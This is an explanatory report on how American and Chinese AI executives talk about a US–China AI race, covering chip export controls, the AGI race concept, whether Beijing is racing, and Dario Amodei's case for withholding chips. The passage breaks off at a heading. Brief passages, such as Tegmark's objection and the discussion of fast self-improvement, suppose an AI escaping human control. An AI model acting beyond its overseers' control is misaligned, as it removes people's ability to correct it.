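# How American and Chinese AI executives talk about a US–China race

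## The companies, the chips and the policies behind the argument

American executives and investors in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its development as a race between the United States and China. They bring up the race when they want something from Washington, such as a rule on chip exports, faster permits for power plants or freedom from state regulation. When discussing the rivalry, the heads of Chinese AI companies tend to talk about the gap between their models and American ones, the computing power they lack, and making at home what American law stops them from buying.

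American and Chinese AI executives run similar businesses. Both groups build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and both want the rest of the world to use them. Yet they describe their rivalry very differently. They may believe different things about AI or want different things from their governments, or companies that are ahead may simply talk differently from companies that are behind. These explanations are hard to separate because they would mostly lead to the same differences in what executives say.

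*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that a developer uses to train an AI model and then run it for users. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model of early 2025 is an ordinary one now. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

AGI is the vaguest of these terms, and it has no exact Chinese equivalent. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article sharply critical of race talk, says the Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less dramatic. But it also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to pursue AGI. Transformer covers AI policy and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, one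 of the companies in this report.

### The American speakers

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, founded by researchers who left OpenAI alarmed at how fast it was moving. Both companies depend on selling access to frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but it also builds models and spends heavily on data centers.

Alexandr Wang made his name with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and moved to Meta in 2025. Scale also sells to the Pentagon; Transformer mentions a $249 million deal in 2022. Wang was still at Scale when he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Alex Karp is chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies language models to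 militaries and has won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion.

All of these companies need chips, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su have led companies that sell them. Huang co-founded Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and ran it until he resigned on November 12, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). He therefore had a commercial interest in chip sales when he spoke publicly about China before that date. Su runs AMD, Nvidia's nearest American rival. Chinese AI labs compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are customers for Nvidia and AMD, or would be if both governments allowed it.

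Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are investors, though Sacks was also a policymaker. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs technology start-ups and has fought AI safety legislation. Sacks is a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures. Trump named him White House AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024. He stepped down in March 2026 after presiding over a loosening of limits on chip shipments to China, as Bose reported for Reuters.

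Sacks went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, to which Trump had just appointed Andreessen, Huang, Su and Zuckerberg. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Altman was not on the list. Amodei was not on it either. Five of these nine Americans therefore received a formal channel to the president, so it is hard to treat their statements about China as outside commentary.

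### The Chinese speakers

The Chinese executives are harder to quote. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, avoids conferences and has never appeared live on Chinese television, according to The Economist's *China's mysterious new billionaires are conquering the world* (2026), even though a funding round valuing his company at $71 billion has made him far richer than Altman or Amodei. Because he has said so little on the record, any comparison relies heavily on each remark, perhaps too heavily.

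Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, spun a company out of his laboratory in 2019. It became known as Zhipu and is now called Z.ai. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu set out to build a model at that level. Yang Zhilin studied under Tang at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and returned to China to found Moonshot AI. *中国AI为什么追得这么快？* (2026) ("Why is Chinese AI catching up so fast?"), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, relays this history from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

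Moonshot is best known for its Kimi series of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to MoneyWeek's profile *Yang Zhilin* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of AI and chip stocks. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language and video models.

Eddie Wu and Ren Zhengfei speak for much larger firms. Wu is chief executive of Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group whose open Qwen models had passed three billion downloads by August 2026 (Parekh, *China's AI Academics turned Super Entrepreneurs*, 2026). Alibaba and its competitor Tencent have both invested in Moonshot while also competing with it, according to a Chinese magazine article that appears in English in Zhou's *The Thirty-Something Coup* (2026). Ren founded Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment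 and phones. Huawei also designs the Ascend line of AI chips, so Ren's position is the closest of the six to Huang's.

The Chinese companies have all had much less money to spend than their American rivals. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Chinese technology companies spent less than a fifth as much as their American peers, 凤凰网 reports. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

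### Why chips are the chokepoint

Developers can be short of chips as well as money. To train a large model, a developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and constantly pass results to one another. Training speed therefore depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast they communicate. Weaker chips can do the job in principle, but the developer then needs more of them, more electricity and more engineering to coordinate them. Running the finished model for users (*inference*) also takes chips, so a company that is short of them may have to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

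Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia and AMD design theirs in the United States, but factories in Taiwan produce them, using machines from a few suppliers, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and few companies make that either. A government with power over any one of these steps can cut off everyone who depends on it, and the US government has leverage over several.

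It uses that leverage through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of them need a license. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the two main ways of doing this. BIS can control a technology, so that anyone shipping it to certain countries must apply for a license, or it can put a particular company on its Entity List, as it did with Huawei during Trump's first term. The rules also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can claim authority over a chip from a Taiwanese factory because the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make it.

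In October 2022 the Biden administration applied these export controls to AI. BIS required licenses for chips above certain technical thresholds, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS rewrote the thresholds to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area), which covered the new chips as well. Nvidia then released the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory and suits inference. BIS began requiring a license for the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved sales that summer on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

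The effect of a license requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. It then switched to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, on condition that an independent American laboratory tests them first, and Trump put a 25% tariff on the chips as they enter the United States for that testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises doubts about whether the tariff is legal. The administration ended the presumption of denial without any new law from Congress. Because officials can change the rule so easily, executives have reason to lobby them, and Huang and Amodei have pushed in opposite directions.

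Chinese companies can also use chips outside China by renting time on them in data centers in, say, Malaysia. In its last days the Biden administration tried to close this route with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried again with a rule on chip sales to third-party data centers abroad. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule adds a license requirement for five more countries. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

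### From the 2017 plan to the Beijing summit

American worry about losing to China in AI goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. The US imposed chip controls on China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump returned to office, and in July of that year each government published an AI plan. In May 2026, Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and they agreed on "constructive strategic stability", Caixin Global (2026) reported. Huang joined the delegation at the last minute, in Alaska, but the US trade representative said afterward that the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions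 ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) noted that Trump was due in China again in the same week of November 2026 that his Commerce Department announced its data-center rule.

R1 did more than any other release to change the American mood. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, and DeepSeek published its weights for anyone to use. The Economist recalls panic among Western rivals. Sacks concluded that the race was very close and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall below the 2022 threshold, so R1 is ambiguous evidence about the export controls. They may have failed to hold DeepSeek back, or the first version may have still allowed sales of chips powerful enough for its needs.

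The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 seem to show the contrast in language clearly. On July 23 the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose first line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more domestic infrastructure, and diplomacy built on exports, standards and security. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which has thirteen points about international cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* outlines both plans, and several of its contributors interpret the Chinese plan as a bid for influence too, despite its friendly wording.

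However, comparing the two documents, especially by their titles alone, makes the policies look further apart than they are, because the American plan is a set of instructions for domestic policy, while the Chinese one was released through the conference and mainly addresses foreign governments. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds the two governments converging despite the plans' different wording. Both want to spread AI through their own industries, promote exports and open models, and treat safety as a real but secondary concern. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds a deeper split, with the United States relying on the most capable models and China on putting good-enough ones to work everywhere. Both accounts may be right, since the first mostly compares stated aims and the second looks at where the effort goes.

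## What people mean when they call AI a race

It is unclear whether the United States and China agree on what would count as winning the AI race, or whether either has decided for itself. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what "winning" would look like. American executives still talk about winning, and they can mean at least four things: building AGI before China does, selling AI to most of the world, having the stronger military, or just having a better product than a Chinese competitor.

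It matters which race people mean, because selling chips abroad is a way to win world market share but may help the other side in a race to AGI. Coming second is also much worse in some of these races than in others.

### The race to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define the first contest most carefully, although they think nobody should enter it. A country races to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to speed up its own development and get there first. It will then avoid rules that slow its own companies and try to slow its competitors.

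The finish line is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI needs an end point like this to count as a race. Countries compete to have bigger economies, but there is no GDP race, because no country reaches a size at which it has won.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the argument that AI could give one country power over all the others, drawing on the writings of people who accept it. First, AI becomes good enough to do AI research. From then on, the speed of a country's progress depends mostly on how good its AI already is, so a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability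 to retaliate, or missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, it uses or threatens to use these weapons to shut down everyone else's AI programs, which makes its lead permanent.

On this view, coming second means losing everything, at least if a hostile government comes first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays on the subject have reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. Amodei has also written about turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. Transformer traces how these ideas spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT and became a strategy of using chips to hold China back.

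Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to show why racing can look rational. Two countries each decide whether to race. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other country does, racing gives a higher payoff (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters to this result.

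They then cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because rushing makes accidents and wars more likely. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate anyone. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A long lead is also hard to keep. Competitors can steal a model's weights, train their own models on its outputs (*distillation*), or sabotage the data centers where the leader trains its next model. And a country that lets its AI improve itself very quickly may lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage.

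With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, since it gets 3 either way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races (1 instead of 0). Their argument therefore depends heavily on what the other country does or could be persuaded to do. They reply that no country is certain to race, and that each is less likely to if the other refrains.

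Other critics doubt how much a country would gain by winning. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state with AGI would gain power only if it applied it to valuable tasks, and did so more cheaply than the alternatives. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, recalls that many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly lasted four years.

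In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman asks what would happen in the six months between the first country reaching AGI and the second doing so that could put the winner in a different category. People who accept the dominance argument answer that if AI is doing the research, six months could bring years' worth of progress. That depends on how sharply progress accelerates, which nobody knows yet.

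Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, also wonders how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT says there is a case that some form of it already has. If so, two countries could cross this finish line without either noticing or dominating the other.

### Market share, weapons and catching up

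A race for market share is about *diffusion*, the spread of one country's AI products around the world. It has no natural finish line, so somebody has to choose one, such as most of the world's developers building on American models. Winning brings revenue, influence over technical standards and some leverage over countries that depend on the technology. Edelman compares it to 5G mobile networks, which the United States rolled out widely while its security officials despaired at relying on foreign hardware. Drexel would include values among the stakes, since Chinese rules require frontier AI systems to uphold "core socialist values" and those systems are now sold abroad.

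Coming second in this race is only a partial loss, because a supplier with a third of the market still has a business and customers can switch back. It is also not obvious who is ahead, since China may lead in use while the United States leads in revenue. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But in his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan said that American companies earn far more revenue directly from their models, because most of them charge for access.

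Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was describing a military race, or at least borrowing its vocabulary, when he said that America could not lose the "AI arms race" to China. A military race also has no finish line, because each side keeps responding to the other's improvements. The prize is an advantage in a war, or enough strength to deter one. Falling behind in a particular capability could be dangerous, even for a few months. Chan gives the example of China being the first to have a model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and trying it out on American cyber defenses.

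But a better model does not necessarily make a stronger military. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones. A country that is behind in AI can also still retaliate. The military race becomes the AGI race only if one side's lead grows so large that the other can no longer retaliate. Both sides can also lose. Edelman worries that in a crisis, such as one over a downed plane, AI could leave officials less time to talk to each other before somebody shoots.

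Commercial catching up is the most ordinary of the four. A company that is behind tries to match the leader's current model, so the finish line moves whenever the leader releases a new one. Winning brings customers, but a company in second place can still do good business if its product is cheap enough. Edelman reports that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5% as much as the American alternatives.

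Executives and officials easily switch between these meanings, partly because the same measurement can be used with all of them. Sacks once estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI. To a company choosing a chatbot, that would mean the Chinese product is nearly as good, but somebody who expects a decisive strategic advantage within a few years could conclude that the free world is half a year from disaster. Nearly all of the alarm comes from the assumption about how the race will end.

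### A test for race framing

*Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. There is no standard way to decide whether a statement does this. A workable test is to check whether the speaker names a rival country, refers to a finish line, presents the stakes as national and not just the company's, and wants a policy from the government.

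The first three questions are about what the statement claims, and the fourth is about what the speaker uses it for. Someone can sincerely believe in the race without asking for anything, and plenty of lobbying never mentions China. A statement that gets four yeses is race framing in its fullest form, but many get two or three, or get a yes only if the listener fills in something left unsaid. Below are the answers for four hard cases.

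| Statement | Rival country? | Finish line? | National stakes? | Policy request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang: "America Must Win the AI War" | Implied | Implied, but undefined | Yes | Implied |
| Sacks: the world should run on the American technology stack | Implied | Yes, though the winning share is vague | Yes | Yes, exports |
| A Chinese founder: my company trails by a year | Perhaps | No | No | No |
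| A Chinese executive: our goal is AGI | No | Yes | No | No |

The slogan in Wang's advertisement of January 2025 is race framing, although it does not mention China. Few readers would have thought of any other rival, and DeepSeek had released R1 the day before. The slogan uses the word "war", which is stronger than "race" because it implies harm to the loser. It does not define winning or name a policy, so one could attach almost any policy to it. But Wang's company supplies the Pentagon, and he presumably wanted something from the government when he addressed an advertisement to the new president.

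Sacks has a clearer finish line. In his account, America wins if the world builds on the American *technology stack*, the layers of an AI system from chips and cloud services up to models and applications. This is a race for market share, and it doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, or ever. In The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that the Trump administration as a whole seemed more skeptical of AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with the stack, but still spoke of a contest that only one side can win. The fourth question is harder to apply to Sacks because he was a White House official for much of this period, and was often defending existing policy rather than asking for a policy as an executive would.

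A founder who says his company is a year behind OpenAI is making a comparison. He may well mention America because the leading companies are there, but a gap between two companies has no winner and no end. If he adds that China as a nation cannot accept the gap, he makes the stakes national, and if he then asks Beijing for chips, he is also making a policy request. It is therefore risky to classify Chinese statements about the gap from a single quoted line.

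The last case is the most likely to mislead, because a company can want AGI without its country being in a race for it. In September 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond human abilities. That goal is as ambitious as any Altman describes, but Wu named no rival country in that statement and did not describe a victory for China.

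### Is China racing to AGI?

The argument that the US should sprint to build AGI assumes that China is sprinting too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as one of the argument's four assumptions, along with the claims that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive strategic advantage, and that it matters greatly which country gets it. The assumption about China is the easiest to check now because it concerns what a country is doing rather than how a future technology will work.

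Americans have misjudged a rival's effort before. In a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the host Tristan Harris recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when a government report credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of intercontinental missiles. It had four, but by the time this became clear, the United States had greatly accelerated its nuclear buildup.

#### What Beijing's plans contain

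The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's main plan for spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, government and the rest of the economy. Selina Xu, a technology analyst on the same podcast, pointed out that it does not mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI cautiously, with a call to "explore pathways toward the development of" it.

Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks even this is a real change. In 2017 one could safely translate the Chinese phrase as general-purpose AI. The new plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it presumably refers to something else. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the plan uses the mild verb "explore" when the government could have set a target. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled"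 is Silicon Valley slang for believing that AGI is near and will change everything.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), by Jamestown Foundation fellow Matthew Johnson, makes the strongest case on the other side. Johnson argues that Beijing treats frontier research and diffusion as two halves of one strategy, so evidence that it pursues diffusion does not show that it neglects frontier research. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which people would readily call race language if an American executive had said it.

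Johnson also cites a long list of institutions. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for AGI in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures that included exploring new paths toward AGI, and Shanghai started its own AGI program in April 2025. These commitments by public bodies make it hard to argue that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI.

But the list is weaker evidence than Johnson suggests. The translation problem affects some of it. Inner Mongolia, for example, held a "general artificial intelligence" application competition for more than 120 companies, which were probably not all trying to build a machine that matches the human mind. Johnson also relies on inference. He concludes that the AI+ Initiative "effectively" makes applied AGI a national benchmark because the plan promotes AI agents and foundation models, and he finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech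 by Xi that did not use the term. If a plan is evidence for the race whether or not it mentions AGI, it is hard to see what Beijing could publish that would count as evidence against it.

#### Where the money and chips go

Spending is less open to interpretation than wording. In his testimony, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. That averages over $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly average, and Alibaba is one of the biggest spenders in China.

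This is strong evidence that Chinese companies are not racing toward AGI as fast as American companies are, but weaker evidence about what they want. Given the shortage of money and chips, even a Chinese company desperate to reach AGI might spend no more than Alibaba does.

Chan's own explanation is that China is running several other races. It is competing to use limited computing power more efficiently, to spread the use of AI at home and abroad, and to put AI into physical things such as cars, phones and robots. He thinks China is not doing all of this by choice, since scarce chips make efficiency necessary. But it means that Americans who look only at the frontier may misjudge the competition. American Affairs similarly complains that Americans grade the race by their own preferred measures, such as model benchmarks and timelines to AGI, although it considers Beijing's desire to lead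 internationally in AI beyond dispute.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judges whether China is racing to AGI by how its government uses scarce chips. He told the Center for Humane Technology that if China had five million leading chips, which is probably too generous, a government that wanted to win that race would gather them for one giant project. Instead, under the AI+ Initiative, the government is telling local officials all over the country to use AI in hospitals and factories, which also requires chips. Sheehan does not rule out a secret data center in a bunker in western China, but Xu doubts that anyone could smuggle in enough chips for it without American intelligence agencies or Nvidia noticing.

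Beijing's later response to a change in US chip controls supports Sheehan's argument. Chan reports that after Washington loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. A government that believed AGI was a few years away, and that whoever built it first would dominate the world, would surely have bought every H200 it could get. Chan sees one Chinese effort that resembles the Manhattan Project, but its goal is a self-sufficient chip industry.

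#### What the companies want

Chan treats the AGI ambitions of Liang and Wu as exceptions to his general picture. According to Qian, Liang has said that DeepSeek is betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and *multimodality*, which means handling images, sound and other inputs as well as text. Sheehan thinks Liang's views about AGI and computing power are fairly close to Altman's. But he adds that we can't tell where China is heading from one founder's belief, since Liang has to work with the chips, talent and government he has.

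Z.ai is a less familiar example. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. He said this shortly before the company went public, so he may have been speaking partly to investors. But Qian finds versions of the same idea among Chinese academics and state-backed laboratories, which makes it less likely to be only a sales pitch.

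Many of these people think AGI will need *embodied AI*, meaning robots and other machines that learn by acting on their surroundings. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a test of this approach in Wuhan and plans to extend it nationwide. The leading American labs favor *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor. The Chinese route is slower and depends less on chips and more on factories, which China has in abundance. Qian suspects this is part of its appeal. If she is right, the two countries could both be trying to build AGI without being in the same race.

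She also gives a reason to distrust any reading of Chinese vocabulary, including the reassuring ones. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai had already described a system that feeds its own experience back into training and discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. An American lab would call this early recursive self-improvement, but neither organization used that term or its Chinese equivalent. Companies automate coding because it is useful, and they can make a lot of progress toward AGI without announcing it as a goal.

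#### What would settle it

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who say flatly that China is not racing to AGI, do not deny that Chinese companies build excellent models. Johnson, who calls AGI central to Beijing's strategy, agrees that Beijing cares enormously about diffusion. Edelman fits neither camp. He thinks a sense of racing is more deeply built into China's politics than into America's, where it more often serves to justify policies after the fact. But he also thinks Beijing is pursuing applications while the American labs pursue AGI.

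The underlying disagreement is whether Beijing would give up other things to be first. Better Chinese models cannot settle this, because China would build them whether it wanted AGI or better factory software. Speeches are not much help either. It would be stronger evidence of a race if Beijing stopped its companies from releasing their best models as open weights, since a country racing for world domination would not normally let its rival download its results. Restrictions on researchers' travel are also evidence of a race, and Harris said in 2025 that China had begun to track the passports of DeepSeek's employees. That is a reason to take Johnson's side seriously, although a government might do the same to protect any valuable company.

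Beijing's reaction to the American lead is also evidence. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a panel in Washington: if Xi believed what the American labs say about AI, wouldn't he find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable? The panel mostly failed to answer. Xi has so far tolerated the lead, and the simplest explanation is that he does not believe the labs, or did not at the time. He may also believe them but expect AGI to take long enough for China to build its own chips first, in which case it would make sense for China to turn away the H200 as part of a longer campaign.

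That second possibility is hard to rule out, and opinion in Beijing may be shifting. CNAS judged in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, though it was still not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. On present evidence, a few Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while their government wants to lead the world in AI but has not committed much to reaching AGI first. This assessment would have to change if Beijing started diverting chips from hospitals and factories to DeepSeek.

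## Export controls: one race, two opposite conclusions

In September 2025, Dario Amodei and Lisa Su both spoke at a summit in Washington where nearly everyone agreed that the United States must win an AI race with China. They disagreed about selling chips to China, which the Trump administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD do in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country", since chips might be the only advantage America had left. Su thought the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but she also wanted AI systems based on American technology to spread worldwide. Axios hosted the summit, and its article *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded that people can use the race to support almost any position in AI policy.

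Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, came closest to explaining the disagreement. He told the same audience that the United States needed a "metric for winning", and that his was market share. By that measure, every American chip sold in China helps the United States, whereas Amodei, who cares about which country has the most powerful AI, sees the sale as helping China.

### Amodei's case for withholding chips

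Amodei has made his argument in several essays. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will probably exist within a few years.
2. A country that has it will gain a large and perhaps lasting military and economic advantage over countries that don't.
3. Building it takes millions of advanced chips, and China cannot make enough of its own in time.
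4. Well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting the chips elsewhere.
5. It would be very dangerous for the Chinese Communist Party to have such AI first, or even at the same time as the democracies.
6. The United States should therefore tighten the controls.

Amodei makes the fullest argument for export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Many people had concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought, because DeepSeek had made a good model cheaply. Amodei thought they misunderstood how companies spend money. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If engineers then double the efficiency of training, a company can reach 40% for $5 million, but it will still spend the full $10 million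 to get a better model instead of saving the difference.

He guessed that such improvements were cutting the cost of any given level of AI ability by about three quarters each year, so DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one should expect. He still expected total spending to keep rising until, in 2026 or 2027, somebody spent tens of billions of dollars on millions of chips and built AI smarter than almost everyone.

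If China then also had millions of chips, both countries would have this AI. Amodei thought China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China did not have the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the AI. They could use it to build even better AI, so their lead might last.

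On this view, R1 did not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei didn't think the controls were designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

He added that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. This is a real problem for his position, because chips used to design weapons can also be used to design drugs, and an export rule can't block one use while allowing the other. The newsletter ChinaTalk raised the same tension with him in a 2025 interview.

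#### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Chips were originally one part of a broader plan, the "entente" strategy that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its rivals would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same deal.

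The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy went against America's security interests. He objected mainly that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition might win the race and then lose control of the AGI it had built.

By January 2026 the Trump administration was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, and Amodei's language had become much harsher. "I think this is crazy," he said at Davos, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from that month, he repeated the comparison to mock the market-share argument. He wrote that selling chips to spread the American technology stack was like arming North Korea and then bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings.

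That essay also gave more weight to repression inside China. Amodei worried that a government with powerful AI could find everyone who disagreed with it and become nearly impossible to overthrow, even if it never conquered anybody. This worry would apply just as much if China came second in the race. Export controls are also less able to address it. Delaying Chinese AI by a few years may preserve an American lead through the years that matter most, but it only postpones the repression.

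Later in 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips freely with each other and deny them to outsiders. He endorsed two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as first steps toward tighter controls. He also wrote that a country even three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

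In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for slowing AI development and for more measures against China. He wrote that these measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, who called the essay contradictory. Amodei admitted that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, yet wanted to hold China back. China's foreign ministry responded more mildly, calling for cooperation and warning against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026).

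Xiang has a point, but the two demands can be compatible. A country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, and a rival that is far behind may have more reason to negotiate. But a government that has just lost access to chips may assume that a proposal to slow down is another way to keep it behind. It's not clear which effect would be larger.

Amodei's dates have also moved. In January 2025 he expected the decisive AI in 2026 or 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he thought another year or two of progress would probably be enough, and in September 2026 he wrote about a window of three to five years, which could last until 2031. These forecasts predict slightly different things, since AI could arrive in 2027 and matter most in 2030. But the length of the window is important to his argument, because Chinese chipmakers, who can do very little in a year, might do a lot in five.

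### The case for selling

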